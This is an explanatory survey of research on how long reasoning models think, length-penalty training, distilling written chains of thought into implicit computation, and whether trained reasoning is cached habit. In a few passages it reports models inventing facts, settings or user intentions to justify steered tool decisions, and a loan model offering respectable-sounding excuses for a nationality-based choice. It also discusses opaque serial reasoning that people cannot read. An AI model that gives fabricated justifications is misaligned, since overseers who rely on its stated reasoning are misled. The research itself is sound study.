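Models also stop too soon, or give up on good ideas. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ and R1 often abandoned promising approaches to hard problems, and switched approaches more often when their answers were wrong. Never thinking at length would be worse. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off scored 96.3 percent on simple questions but only 14.9 percent on problems that call for reasoning.

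This defence works well for problems with hidden difficulties but poorly for simple ones like 2 + 3. It also assumes that models cannot tell easy problems from hard ones, which seems to be only partly true. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that a model's early layers already distinguish problems by complexity, and that its internal activations contain information about whether its answer is right. They conclude that models do not use this information reliably to decide when to stop. For example, R1 raises doubts early about problems with missing numbers but does not reliably stop there.

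### Putting a price on length

If much of a model's long reasoning is habit, retraining it with different length penalties should shorten the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The loss should be larger if long reasoning were mostly a sensible precaution.

De Sabbata and colleagues built a reward from the value of computation. For a question x, right answer y and chain of thought z with l(z) tokens, the reward is

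log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × l(z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The researchers sampled four chains of thought per question, kept those with above-average rewards, and fine-tuned the model on them. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 146 tokens of reasoning and was about as accurate as a version trained only on reasoning that led to right answers, which averaged 215 tokens.

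The researchers also tested whether their models had learned to match the amount of reasoning to the problem or just to reason less. They divided the test questions into easy ones, which the original model could answer without reasoning, and hard ones, which it could not. One of their models wrote up to half as much on the easy questions as on the hard ones, a larger difference than in the comparison models. These were small models with short chains of thought, so the result may not carry over to models like R1.

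With long chains of thought, the same penalty for every question can be harmful. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found that accuracy on easy problems stayed high under a uniform length penalty but dropped sharply on hard ones. Their own method scales the penalty by the pass rate ρ, which is the share of the model's rollouts on a question that are right:

reward = correctness − [1 − cos(πρ/2)] × P

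P runs from 0 for the shortest rollout in the group to 1 for the longest. The longest rollout loses about 0.80 if seven of eight rollouts are right, and about 0.02 if only one is right. Early in training, the method also supplies the start of each response so that the penalty doesn't remove essential first steps.

A seven-billion-parameter model that had learned its reasoning from R1 went from using an average of 7,431 tokens per problem to 3,293 across four mathematics tests, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.5 percent. On science, programming and instruction-following tests outside its training, its responses became 26 to 33 percent shorter, also without losing accuracy. More than half of the model's mathematical reasoning was apparently unnecessary, so it is hard to see it as a sensible precaution.

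It is less clear whether the model learned to judge difficulty. Its responses became 55 percent shorter on both GSM8K, the easiest of the four tests, and AIME 2024, one of the hardest. It might have learned to stop sooner on every kind of problem, or its AIME responses may have been just as wasteful as its GSM8K responses. A smaller model trained the same way adapted more, shortening its responses by 64 percent on GSM8K and 43 percent on AIME 2024. AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose between thinking and answering directly, was also more selective with the larger model (41 and 22 percent), but saved fewer tokens overall.

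The definition of difficulty also matters. Wan and colleagues estimate it partly from the length of a strong model's response to the question. Caldarella and colleagues object to this kind of measure because overthinking can lengthen a response to an easy question. Wan and colleagues' formula, as printed, also penalizes length more on questions it rates as harder. This is the opposite of what PACE does and seems to conflict with their stated aim.

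All these methods calculate the value of thinking during training, using an answer key or a pass rate. The finished model has neither, so it relies only on a learned tendency to stop sooner on some questions than on others.

### Effort settings

Many models now let users choose how much reasoning the model does. According to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. One of the top settings, Ultra, uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner. Earlier models had similar but imprecise controls. When Gema and colleagues requested larger reasoning budgets, models wrote more, but the actual length correlated only modestly with the requested budget.

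A developer can train such a control by including it in the training prompts. Wan and colleagues cite L1, which adds explicit length instructions during reinforcement learning. A developer could similarly give each setting its own penalty per token. In the example of the 98 percent answer, training would then favour the check under a "high" label with no penalty and discourage it under a "low" label with a penalty of 0.02.

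A model trained this way might have learned to weigh the value of thinking against the computation it takes. It might instead have stored several stopping rules and use the label to select one. Each rule could still respond to the problem, so longer reasoning on harder questions under the same label would fit both explanations.

Evidence about the cues that affect how long a model reasons favours stored rules, at least in models from 2025. Hu and colleagues cite findings that the length of a chain of thought often reflects how similar a problem is to the training data, more than how much computation it needs. They also report that some models keep thinking after being told to answer directly, or even discard a correct answer given in the prompt and work it out themselves. In Gema and colleagues' experiments, o3 did better on a trivial question worded to resemble a famous paradox when added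 distractors made the paradox harder to recognize.

Stored rules need not be a defect, because working out the value of every step would take time. Furcy (1999), summarizing a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, notes that they stressed compilation, which turns repeated deliberation into something an agent can apply directly. A compiled rule causes trouble mainly when it is not updated after the trade-offs behind it change.

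The most informative experiment is therefore to change the points awarded for a right answer and deducted for a check. Researchers could keep the effort setting the same and state these points in the prompt, using values absent from the model's training. They could then calculate the value of checking the 98 percent answer.

| Worth of a right answer | Cost of the check | Net value of checking |
|---|---|---|
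| 1 | 0 | +0.008 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 0.02 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.12 |

A model that judges whether more thinking is worthwhile should check in the first and third cases and stop in the other two. Multiplying both numbers by ten should make no difference, because only their ratio matters. A model that has only learned to think longer when the stakes sound high would check more in the fourth case than in the second. If a model's reasoning length instead jumped between a few fixed levels regardless of the prices, that would suggest it uses a small set of stored rules.

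The researchers would first need to measure how much the check helps by interrupting the model many times and comparing its accuracy with and without the check. They would also need to confirm that the model can work out which option is better at the stated prices.

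## From written reasoning to implicit computation

Drivers first think through every gear change, but with practice they can change gear in the middle of a conversation. A language model can similarly learn to answer directly what it used to work out in written steps. The work becomes implicit computation, which takes place in the model's activations and never appears in its text. The answer may have started as sound reasoning, but the model no longer repeats that reasoning, so the answer can become outdated, as a habit can.

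### Programs that store the results of their own search

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s as a general model of thinking that runs on if-then rules. When its rules do not settle what to do next, Soar searches for an answer. Then, in a process called chunking, it traces which facts the answer depended on and creates a new rule with those facts as conditions and the answer as the action. The next time the same facts hold, the new rule applies immediately, without a search.

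Suppose Soar controls a robot whose battery is low, and a search finds that the left door in a hall leads to a charger. Under the new rule, the robot takes the left door whenever it is in that hall with a low battery. If the trace left out that the charger has to be plugged in, the robot will keep taking that door after someone unplugs the charger.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it uses a network to guide a search. The network gives each move a probability p and estimates the game's result as v, and the search counts how often it tries each move. Training adjusts the network to reduce

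(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large parameters.) Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, but the search spends 20, 75 and 5 percent of its visits on them. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the second set of numbers, so the network learns to predict what its own search will find. The next search starts from this better network and can find better moves still.

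The network does not learn everything that search contributes. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, a gap so large that the full program would win practically every game against the network alone.

### Distilling written steps into activations

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried something similar with language models. They started with a teacher model that wrote out its steps, with each layer producing a list of activations for each token. They selected one list per layer, moving from the first layer at the first reasoning token to the last layer near the end of the reasoning.

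They then trained a student model to answer from the question and these activations, without the written steps. Because the teacher would not be available when the system was used, they trained a third model, the emulator, to predict the same activations from the question alone. They then joined the emulator to the student and trained both on correct answers, so the pair could develop a method different from the teacher's.

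Some problems can be solved in more than one way. To count 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator trained to minimize its average error would predict activations halfway between those for the two solutions, which match neither. For word problems, the researchers therefore had the emulator choose among several possible predictions.

GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, scored 2 percent on multiplying two five-digit numbers when trained to answer directly and 96 percent when trained with this method. On GSM8K, it scored only 22 percent with the method.

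### Removing the steps one token at a time

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They trained a model to write its steps, then gradually deleted them from the training examples, starting with the earliest steps.

Long multiplication calculates 12 × 34 by adding 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The model writes every number backwards because it is easier to calculate the last digit first, so its steps are 8 4 + 0 6 3 and its answer is 8 0 4.

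| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to write the 4 without first writing the 8. By stage 3, it has to start the second product without having written any of the first. Each stage removes only a little text, so the model can make a small change to a method that already works. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

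| Task and model | Trained to answer directly | After gradual removal | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

The small network that produced the nine-digit result scored zero when trained on questions and answers alone. It had enough capacity to do the calculation internally, but that training did not find the right parameters. Training with written steps did, and the network could then leave out the steps and answer 11 times faster.

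The method worked less well when training removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, or when it removed the steps from the end. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps, but it scored over 70 percent at four times the usual speed when it still wrote some of them out. Accuracy also fell much more on word problems than on multiplication, probably because the steps in word problems vary from one problem to the next.

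### Where distillation failed

System 2 distillation, another method from 2024, removes the written steps all at once. "System 2" is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. Researchers had Llama 2 70B answer questions by a slow method, such as rephrasing each question first. They kept the answers that repeated attempts agreed on, discarded the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the same model to give those answers directly.

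One task was to join the last letters of two words. The model scored 30 percent when it answered directly, 44.5 percent with the slow method and 98 percent after distillation. The distilled model could outperform the slow method because the filter removed many of that method's mistakes. Without the filter, it scored 87.5 percent. But fine-tuning the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, also raised its score, to 69.5 percent, so some of the gain did not come from compressing the slow method.

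The method also worked for judging which of two responses was better, where the distilled model outperformed its slow version while generating only four tokens. It did poorly on GSM8K. This may be partly due to the data, since only about 57 percent of the roughly 7,500 training answers were right, and Deng and colleagues used 378,000 examples. But the failure also fits the multiplication results, where models had to be trained on the written steps before they could answer without them.

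### What models can do without writing

A model that answers immediately can carry out only as many consecutive operations as its layers allow. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* adopts a measure of this limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. This length is an upper limit, and a model may use much less of it.

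Models' ability to do tasks without written reasoning is improving fairly slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought. This time horizon is growing about half as fast as the one for software agents that write out their reasoning, which Kwa and colleagues found doubles every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The comparison between the two trends is imprecise because they cover different kinds of task and some of Redwood Research's questions test factual recall.

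Training can teach a model to connect facts internally, for example to name the teacher of someone's father. But *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025) finds that this takes a large number of examples.

Answering directly can even work better than reasoning in writing. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to write proofs in logic with models fine-tuned to give only the answer, and tests both on longer problems than they saw in training. Written reasoning helped when problems were varied and took few steps. According to the Kempner Institute's summary, direct answers did better by as much as 50 percentage points when there was little variety and each problem needed a long chain of steps, possibly because long reasoning dilutes the information the answer depends on. The proof-writing models learned from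 fixed, correct proofs, so models that develop their own reasoning through rewards may behave differently.

### The rewrite-grammar experiment

In all these methods, developers decided to remove the reasoning steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe examined whether a model would compress its reasoning when it was rewarded only for its final answers. They built an artificial language in which they could check every step.

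The language has 20 symbols and a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a longer string. Reversing a rule contracts the string back into the symbol. For example, if one rule contracts *ae* to *c* and another contracts *bc* to *a*, then *bae* becomes *bc*, which becomes *a*. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then gave it long strings to contract to a single target symbol, using at most 256 tokens.

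An attempt earned 1 if it followed the required format and ended in the target symbol, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps in between obeyed the rules. The model could solve the easiest problems within the 256 tokens by doing one contraction at a time. Harder problems needed more steps than would fit, so the model could solve them only by finding a shortcut. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3, and the tests added levels 4 and 5.

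Before training it with rewards, the researchers gave the pretrained model many attempts at each of 16 new problems per level. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 62.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

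Across all levels, pass@1024 was 17.5 percent. After training with GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

At first, the model's successful attempts consisted mostly of single contractions, which it became better at. From about training step 5,000, it increasingly used macro contractions, which combine several contractions in one written step, such as turning *bae* directly into *a*. These overtook single contractions at around step 12,500. Later, the model also began using parallel contractions, which shorten two separate parts of the string at once.

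The model's discovery of new macros peaked at around step 10,000, and by the end of training most of the macros in its solutions were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare these reused macros to the chunks William Chase and Herbert Simon described in their 1973 study of chess masters, who perceive familiar groups of pieces as units.

### Why failed attempts mattered

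The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts in the same way, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, many of which broke the rules.

The GRPO calculation explains the difference from rejection fine-tuning. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. Its share of the successes minus its share of the failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less common. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model on both successes, including the one with the invalid step. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so GRPO's advantage over rejection fine-tuning comes from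 training repeatedly on small groups.

Invalid steps were more common in failures partly because they tend to lead away from the target. They would do so less often if the model were given the target, since it could then reach the target in one invalid step. According to the paper's main text, the model is given only the string, but according to an appendix, it is given the target too.

Macros appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained long runs of contractions. In a control experiment with about the same number of contractions scattered more widely, the model developed far fewer macros. It apparently needed practice carrying out contractions one after another before it could combine them.

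### The same result in Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying circuits made of logic gates. They represented the gates with unfamiliar symbols and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to eliminate one gate at a time. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the correct final circuit and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that could be solved one gate at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. All these solutions used at least one valid macro.

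The names of the variables changed with every problem, so the model could not have memorized macros as strings of text. The macros generalized, but only to similar simplifications. The model correctly used one kind of macro that training had never required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. This macro was similar to those needed in training, which remove a part of the circuit that always gives the same value. The model never used absorption, a simplification with a different structure, although it would have worked in 11 circuits.

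### Chunks and the reweighting debate

This experiment supports the idea that training stores reasoning for reuse. To turn *bae* into *a*, the trained model no longer writes the intermediate string *bc*, so any remaining work happens in its activations. If the rules changed so that *ae* no longer contracted to *c*, the macro would be wrong, but the model might well keep using it. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested macros only where the original rules still held. Researchers could test the effect of a rule change in Qwen3-4B by stating in the prompt that one gate now works differently.

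The result also counts against Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones. Here, the untrained model never produced a complete solution at levels 4 and 5 in 1,024 attempts per problem, so a practical amount of sampling would not have found one.

The two views may be closer than they look. Suppose a solution needs five macros in a row, and the untrained model uses each at the right moment with probability 0.1. The model would write a complete solution once in 100,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would have about a 1 percent chance of producing one. If training raised each probability to 0.9, the model would succeed in 59 percent of attempts. Training would only have made existing steps more common, but the model would now often write solutions that it almost never wrote before. Abdulsalam and colleagues take a similar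 view, that the base model has weak component skills and training combines them into procedures.

The token limit also contributed to the compression, because long solutions could not receive the reward. A model with room for tens of thousands of tokens is under much less pressure to shorten its steps.

### Whether implicit answers follow the steps

A model that stops writing its steps may still carry them out internally, or it may learn a shortcut that gives the same answers on its training problems. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found both behaviors in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch to answer chains of additions and subtractions, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, without writing out the steps.

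When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network got every problem of up to five steps right. It scored 99 percent on problems with six steps and nearly 90 percent on those with seven, lengths it had never seen in training. To find out how it solved them, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a slightly different problem and measured the effect on the answer. The network calculated each intermediate result at the end of the corresponding equation and then used it in the next.

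Shuffling the equations in the training data reduced accuracy on five-step problems to around 40 percent, and the network used a shortcut. In the example above, it can ignore the variables and combine the numbers to get 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because b is then −5 and the answer is −1. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the network scored 92 percent when no variable came after a minus sign, 20 percent when one did and 4 percent when two did.

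Larger models showed the same weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two variables came after minus signs. It did better on nine-step problems with no variables after minus signs. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024, so newer ones may do better. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy on questions that connect several facts also fell, by almost a factor of three, when models could no longer rely on direct associations.

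In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) probed two models for intermediate results: the Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained by removing its written steps, and Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu simply told to answer at once. In the Mistral model, the intermediate results appeared in successive layers. On five-step problems, it ran out of layers before finishing and scored 4.8 percent. In Qwen, the probes mostly found only the starting value and the final answer, although the model got 65.2 percent of these problems right.

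Yu concluded that Qwen was relying on experience instead of working through the steps. But Yu probed only the last token of the prompt, whereas Lin and colleagues' network stored its intermediate results at the end of each equation. Qwen might have stored its results there too, where Yu's probes would have missed them.

The evidence that implicit reasoning is fragile is stronger. When Yu listed the same equations in reverse order, the Mistral model's accuracy on three-step problems fell from 78.2 to 13.7 percent, and Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2 to 14.9 percent. Implicit reasoning depended on the surface form of the problem, much as a habit depends on its cue. With written steps, even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored nearly 100 percent in either order.

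### Decisions that precede the reasoning

Compression can also affect reasoning that is still written out, because a model may have largely settled on a response before it starts to write. *Reasoning Theater* found this for easy questions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision to use a tool, such as a weather service or a search function.

Simple probes predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would eventually call a tool, using each model's activations just before the first reasoning token. The probes scored above 0.9 on both sets of test questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning and then recovered. The early and late predictions agreed over 80 percent of the time.

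Some of the questions came with no tools, so a probe could predict the outcome by detecting their absence rather than a decision by the model. The researchers therefore also changed the activations. They subtracted the average activations in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference as the model ran.

At the strongest settings, altering the activations this way reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. A comparable change based on an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it cannot play music. With its activations altered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

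The reasoning often contained excuses for the new decision. When the researchers pushed Qwen towards using a tool on one of the tests, it changed its decision in 62 of 100 cases. Two other language models agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 they found that Qwen had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the decision. The loan model's remarks about money were similarly respectable-sounding excuses for a decision based on nationality.

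However, the researchers applied the change throughout the response, including while the model was reasoning. The experiment shows that this direction in the activations affects the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began. Many decisions also stayed the same despite the change. On one of the tests, GLM kept its original decision in 89 of 100 cases when the researchers pushed it away from using a tool. The early activations seem to represent a strong inclination that the reasoning can still overturn. This inclination may or may not come from training with outcome rewards.

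### Removing steps to see if they matter

If a model has compressed its reasoning, deleting a written step should make little difference to its answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed, which they called the necessity of the steps. They also gave the models each sentence alone to see whether it was sufficient to recover the answer.

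| Model | Necessity, film reviews (%) | Necessity, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their written steps, the opposite of what one would expect if it made those steps irrelevant to the answer. But their grouping of models is partly circular, because they count Grok-4 among the models without such training based on how it behaved in the tests. They acknowledge that its developer has not disclosed how it was trained. They also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which outcome rewards made reasoning less faithful by 10 to 14 points. For o4-mini, the test applies only to the steps in its visible response, because OpenAI does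 not release its raw chains of thought.

Reasoning with low necessity may still be useful, because another sentence may repeat what a deleted one said. In the clearest example, removing a single step from Kimi-K2.5's mathematical reasoning almost never changed the answer, yet the model's accuracy was 94 percentage points higher with reasoning than without it.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used a different measure. They cut off a chain of thought at various points, had the model continue 128 times from each, and calculated how often it reached the right answer. On hard competition problems, this success rate often jumped after a key idea and fell when the model pursued a dead end. An example of a key idea is noticing that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)², which makes it easy to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1.

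Bachmann and colleagues point out that a step may be necessary even if it leaves the success rate unchanged. For example, a model may reliably get a long multiplication right when it writes it out, but be unable to continue without doing so. Such routine steps look like good candidates for compression, but only if the network has enough layers to do them internally.

Other models can also use written steps, an advantage that compression removes. When Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the first 20 percent of a stronger model's reasoning, the weaker models could solve some problems they couldn't solve before. People can also read a written step and find the mistake in it, while an error in a compressed step appears only in its result.

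### Reasoning from compressed steps

Together, these experiments suggest a cycle in which a model works something out in steps, training compresses the steps, and the model then builds on the compressed steps in harder reasoning. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this cycle, though mostly in small models and artificial tasks.

| Link in the cycle | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains conjecture |
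|---|---|---|
| Written steps become implicit | Multiplication and, less completely, school word problems, when developers remove the steps deliberately | That the same happens with long, varied proofs |
| Rewards for final answers compress the steps | The rewrite grammar and Qwen3-4B, with a tight token limit | That it happens in large reasoning models with room to write at length |
| The model reasons from the compressed steps | Reuse of macros on problems too long for single steps | That compressed steps account for much of the progress in released models |
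| Training compresses the new reasoning in turn | AlphaZero, over many rounds of search and training | That language models build macros out of earlier macros, round after round |

The usual training recipe does not complete this cycle on its own. When DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on a selection of sampled responses, the examples still contained the written reasoning, so the model learned to reproduce the steps instead of skipping them. Length penalties come closer to completing the cycle. With the PACE method, a model used less than half as many tokens on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but it might have done so by dropping useless text or by moving useful work into its activations. Researchers could find out which by probing the shortened model for intermediate results that it wrote out before it was trained to be brief.

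## Does recomputation only move caching up a level?

A reasoning model can work out a new answer to every problem and still follow stored procedures for what to consider, what to check and when to stop. A sceptic could therefore argue that recomputation only moves caching up a level, from the answers to the procedures that produce them. The boldest sceptic would conclude from this that the answers are cached as well.

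### The argument and its premises

The bold version has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A trained policy chooses each step of the model's reasoning.
2. That policy is amortized, so training paid for it in advance and the model only evaluates it in use.
3. Amortized responses do not track changes in their own payoff.
4. Therefore, what the model considers, checks and leaves out is cached.
5. Therefore, the model's conclusions are cached too.

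Premise 1 is almost true by construction, because a language model draws each token from probabilities that its parameters determine. It needs a small qualification for agents. When an agent runs a search or opens a file, the result is added to its text, but the policy did not choose what the result contains. An agent that always searches the same database can still find something new there and reason from it.

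Premise 2 is also true, but "amortized" describes when the heavy computation took place, not what the policy computes. A multiplication table on a classroom wall and a pocket calculator were both made in advance, and neither changes with use. The table contains products, so it gives 7 × 8 but not 713 × 829. The calculator contains a method, like the pupil's long division, so it can work out that 713 × 829 is 591,077 although nobody stored that number in it.

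Premise 3 is the weak one. The policy's response is f(x), where x is the model's entire input and f is the function that training fixed. If a change in payoff doesn't change x, the response stays the same. But that is also true of a perfect planner, which cannot respond to a change it has no evidence of. If the change appears in x, for example as a sentence in the prompt, the response may well change, provided training produced an f that uses such information.

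The premise fits a Q-learning agent because the agent's input leaves out the relevant fact, but a language model receives pages of text, which may include it. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the model's reasoning strategy responds to that fact. When von Recum and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning, the models expressed more doubt. But many of the models that Jang and colleagues tested went back to the familiar version of a puzzle after registering that it had changed.

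The step from 4 to 5 has a separate problem, because "cached" changes meaning. In step 4 it can only mean that a fixed procedure determines what the model considers, but in step 5 it has to mean that the conclusion is a stored verdict that new facts don't change. No premise connects the two meanings, and a calculator is a counterexample, since its procedure is fixed but its answers depend on the numbers someone enters.

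In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) finds a similar slip in the work of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who contrasted skills with habits and described habits as automatic. Hertzberg notes that people use "automatically" in two ways. Someone may do a thing automatically because she is so good at it that she no longer needs to pay attention, or she may do it by mistake, as in William James's example of a person who goes to dress for dinner and absent-mindedly undresses and gets into bed. A reasoning strategy can be automatic in the first sense without being automatic in the second, so showing that training stored the strategy does not show which sense applies.

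### File access in three designs

Suppose an agent does office work on a company's computers. Most of its training tasks used documents scattered across many folders, so permission to read the whole shared drive usually helped. The agent could have learned at least three things from this.

An always-request agent requests access at the start of every task. An always-ask agent starts every plan by asking itself whether access would help, then answers from the facts of the task. A look-first agent takes a quick look at what the task needs, and only asks itself that question if the look doesn't settle it.

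On the training tasks, all three would usually end up requesting access, so it would be hard to tell from the requests alone which design an agent had. Two changes to the tasks distinguish the designs. In the first, users attach every document the agent needs and the prompt states this, which makes access useless. In the second, every task needs the shared drive and the prompt states that too. Access is then as valuable as before, but the question is useless because there is nothing to deliberate about.

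Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each unnecessary request, because an administrator has to deal with it. It loses 0.05 points for asking itself whether access would help, and 0.02 for a quick look. The table shows what each agent does and how many points it loses to useless requests and to thinking about access over 100 tasks.

| Agent | Access is useless | Asking is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Always-request | Requests access every time (100 points) | Requests access every time (0 points) |
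| Always-ask | Asks, answers no, makes no request (5 points) | Asks, answers yes, requests access (5 points) |
| Look-first | Looks, makes no request (2 points) | Looks, requests access without asking (2 points) |

The always-request agent fails the devaluation test. It does best when every task needs access, but only because its fixed response happens to be correct in that case. The always-ask agent caches the decision to ask about access but works out the answer each time, so it responds immediately when the value of access changes but not when the value of asking changes.

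This is a reason to doubt that recomputation only moves caching up a level. When access became useless, caching the question instead of the request cut the waste from 100 points to 5. The exact reduction depends on these invented point values, but a stale question will generally do less damage than a stale action when thinking uses far fewer resources than acting.

The look-first agent has no habit about access, but it habitually examines what a task needs, even when asked only to run one command that the user supplies. A designer could add a step that decides whether to look, but that step would then be the fixed one.

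An extra step like this is not always worthwhile. If a quick look settles the matter in a share q of tasks, the look-first agent spends 0.02 + 0.05 × (1 − q) per task on thinking about access, and the always-ask agent spends 0.05. Looking first therefore uses less only if q is above 0.4. In an office where the look settles 30 percent of cases, always asking is the better design, even though the question is often unnecessary. Always asking becomes a problem when the agent keeps doing it after circumstances change, as it does in both altered environments, where a quick look would settle every task (q = 1).

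To find out which design a real model resembles, researchers would have to count its requests and look for the question in its reasoning. A chain of thought that never mentions access would be weak evidence, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could often predict a model's decision to use a tool from its activations before it had written anything.

### Learning that continues after the weights stop changing

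The main objection to the level argument is that slow, model-free training can produce a system that plans. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues made this case in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). On the standard account, the brain chemical dopamine signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, and this signal gradually strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues proposed that the same slow process trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second learning system that works much faster and by different rules.

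They demonstrated the idea with a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed that action. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over a long series of related tasks. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks.

In the simplest task, the network chose repeatedly between two slot-machine arms. Each arm paid out with its own probability, which changed between episodes. With its weights frozen, the network tried both arms of each new pair and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem. It must have been learning in its activations, because nothing else could change. In another task, it learned faster when the payoffs were unstable, as people do. Its learning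 rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 the training algorithm had used to adjust its weights.

Another simulation bears on whether trained responses can track changes in reward. It copied an experiment in which monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen to get juice. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the sides swapped now and then. After an unexpected result on one side, the network immediately revised its prediction for the other, before it had experienced the change there. A Q-value for the other side would have stayed the same until the agent tried that side again.

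The researchers also gave the network a two-stage choice like the slot-machine game that Dezfouli and Balleine used. The frozen network behaved like a planner, and its errors in predicting reward closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to those of a model-free one.

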